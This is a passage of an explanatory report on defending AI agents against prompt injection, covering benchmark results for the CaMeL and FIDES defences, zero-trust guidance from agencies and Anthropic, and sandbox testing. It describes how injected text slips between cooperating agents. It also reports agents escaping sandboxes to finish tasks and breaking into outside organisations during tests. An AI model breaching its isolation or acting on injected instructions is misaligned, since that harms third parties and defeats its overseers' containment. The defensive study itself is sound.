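| Agent | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when nobody attacked |
|---|---|---|
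| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 50% |

The policy checks stopped every attack with or without the rest of FIDES. Hiding data and asking restricted questions recovered only some of the lost work. FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent with policy checks when using GPT-4o, and 16 points more when using o1, a stronger OpenAI model.

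In about 20 of the 97 tasks, mostly in banking and Slack, the right steps depend on what the agent reads. For example, an agent may have to open a file and follow the payment instructions in it. FIDES blocks many such payments, and Costa and colleagues regard this as correct because the system can't distinguish a false bill from a real one. A company that wants an agent to pay bills would need another way to decide which bills to trust.

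Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on models newer than those two. They divided AgentDojo's tools among two to four specialised agents and added a coordinating agent to assign them work. They ran 949 attacks against each model in each arrangement.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With CaMeL extended across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
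| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When CaMeL protected each agent separately, every successful attack got through where one agent passed work to another. CaMeL kept untrusted text away from each agent's own planning model, but the coordinating agent put some of that text into its instructions to the next agent, whose planning model treated it as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that, in any such group of agents, at least one request can cause this if one of their tools returns untrusted data and the agents can freely pass results on.

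One way to contain AI agents is to send instructions and data between them separately. The receiving agent's planning model reads the instructions, which must not contain anything that came from a tool. The data arrives as a named value that the model can't see. This is like a firewall rule that applies to data wherever it goes, instead of to each connection.

On AssetOpsBench, a second benchmark in which agents share professional tasks, using CaMeL in each agent also reduced the share of completed tasks, by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The extended version lowered the share by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

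For GPT-5.5, CaMeL reduced the number of completed tasks without stopping any additional attacks. It can still be useful, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed and real attackers adapt. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time on the first attempt, but 5 to 6 per cent of the time within 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. An attacker can easily send 100 messages. A resistant model is therefore less likely than a fixed plan to make an attack impossible rather than merely tedious.

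The researchers also ran CaMeL without any policies on where data may go, so their results are weak evidence about attacks that leave the plan unchanged, like the false order number. One of the researchers works for a security company.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which compared several defences, is less favourable to CaMeL. It found that none of the attacks selected from existing tests succeeded against a recent model, even without a defence. New attacks that the researchers generated succeeded in 17.5 per cent of cases against the undefended agent, 2.5 per cent against CaMeL, and 7.5 per cent against PromptArmor, which looks for injected instructions and removes them. However, CaMeL's utility, its score for completing tasks, was only 27.5 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for PromptArmor.

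All of these percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases. CaMeL would then have failed once and PromptArmor three times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The filter looks like the better choice for tasks where a leak would be a nuisance, but CaMeL's restrictions are easier to justify where one leak would be serious and an attacker can keep trying.

### Official guidance and its critics

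Government agencies and Anthropic recommend many of the same controls but disagree about how much to entrust to agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, including CISA, NSA and the UK's NCSC, advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, never to give an agent broad access, and to extend its permissions in stages. The agencies also recommend separating high-risk agents from others, preventing agents from changing their own privileges or the logs, and requiring human approval when the stakes are high.

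The agencies don't want companies to treat agents as a separate field of security. They refer readers to the 2020 NIST publication on zero trust by Rose and colleagues, which appeared before companies used agents of this kind. Its principle of granting access for one session at a time applies well to agents. But an agent's session can contain many unrelated tasks, so the company may have to grant access for a shorter period than NIST intended.

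Anthropic's guide, *Zero Trust for AI agents*, sets out three levels of protection to suit organisations' different resources and tolerance for risk. It calls for permissions limited to one task, protected memory and cryptographic identities. But Anthropic does not confine its own agents to low-risk work. It says its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, a level of access it would have rejected a year earlier. The sales office's agent, which handles customer records, probably goes beyond what the agencies recommend, but Anthropic would probably consider the risk manageable.

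The hosts of the podcast Practical AI note that Anthropic has a commercial interest in the guide, since it surely hopes many of the agents companies deploy will use its technology. Clinton's article also presents each control alongside the Anthropic product that provides it. Anthropic's most useful evidence is its account of its own failures, which it had less commercial reason to publish. The agencies may lean toward caution, since they would face criticism after a serious breach but lose little when a company decides against a useful agent.

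Some critics think that identities and sandboxes leave the main problem unsolved. Agentic Mesh's *Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents* argues that an authenticated agent in a sandbox, with an approved list of tools, can still take an action that its current task does not call for. It proposes that a separate service approve each operation and issue a short-lived grant, such as permission to validate one particular invoice. The program that runs the tools would refuse any request without a grant. An agent that delegates work could pass on only a narrower grant.

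The newsletter also promotes a book about agent systems, and it disagrees with Anthropic less than its title suggests, since both recommend limiting permissions to the task. Its argument is still sound, because a permission limited to one task can allow the wrong action within that task. How much such a permission helps depends on how the service granting it learns what the task is. If the service asks the agent, a misled agent may describe the attacker's task instead. In the sales office, the service could use the sender's address, but few tasks have such a simple, independent sign of their purpose.

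Resilient Cyber makes the more practical objection that most organisations have not finished applying zero trust to people and ordinary programs, and that agents add to this work. The audit that found incomplete plans at 17 of 22 federal agencies supports this. A company that doesn't know which connections its customer database needs will struggle to decide which of them an agent should have.

### Testing the isolation

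Even companies that build AI models have failed to isolate them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. Anthropic's models also reached outside organisations from misconfigured test environments, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026).

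A company should therefore test a sandbox before relying on it. From inside the sandbox, a tester can try to reach a destination that is not on the allowlist, open a file outside the permitted folder and use another agent's credential. Each attempt should fail and alert the defenders. The tester should also try the permitted destinations with an account that does not belong to the company, because files could leave Cowork this way.

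The company needs to repeat the tests when it changes the model, even if it changes nothing else, because a sandbox that contained the old model may not contain the new one. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and observes that more capable models are better at finding routes nobody thought to close.

The company should also measure how long it takes to stop an agent. Clinton recommends a single switch that cuts off every agent's connections, including those in active sessions, along with narrower switches for particular groups or tools. If an agent makes one request a second and finding and using the switch takes ten minutes, the agent can make 600 more requests before it stops.
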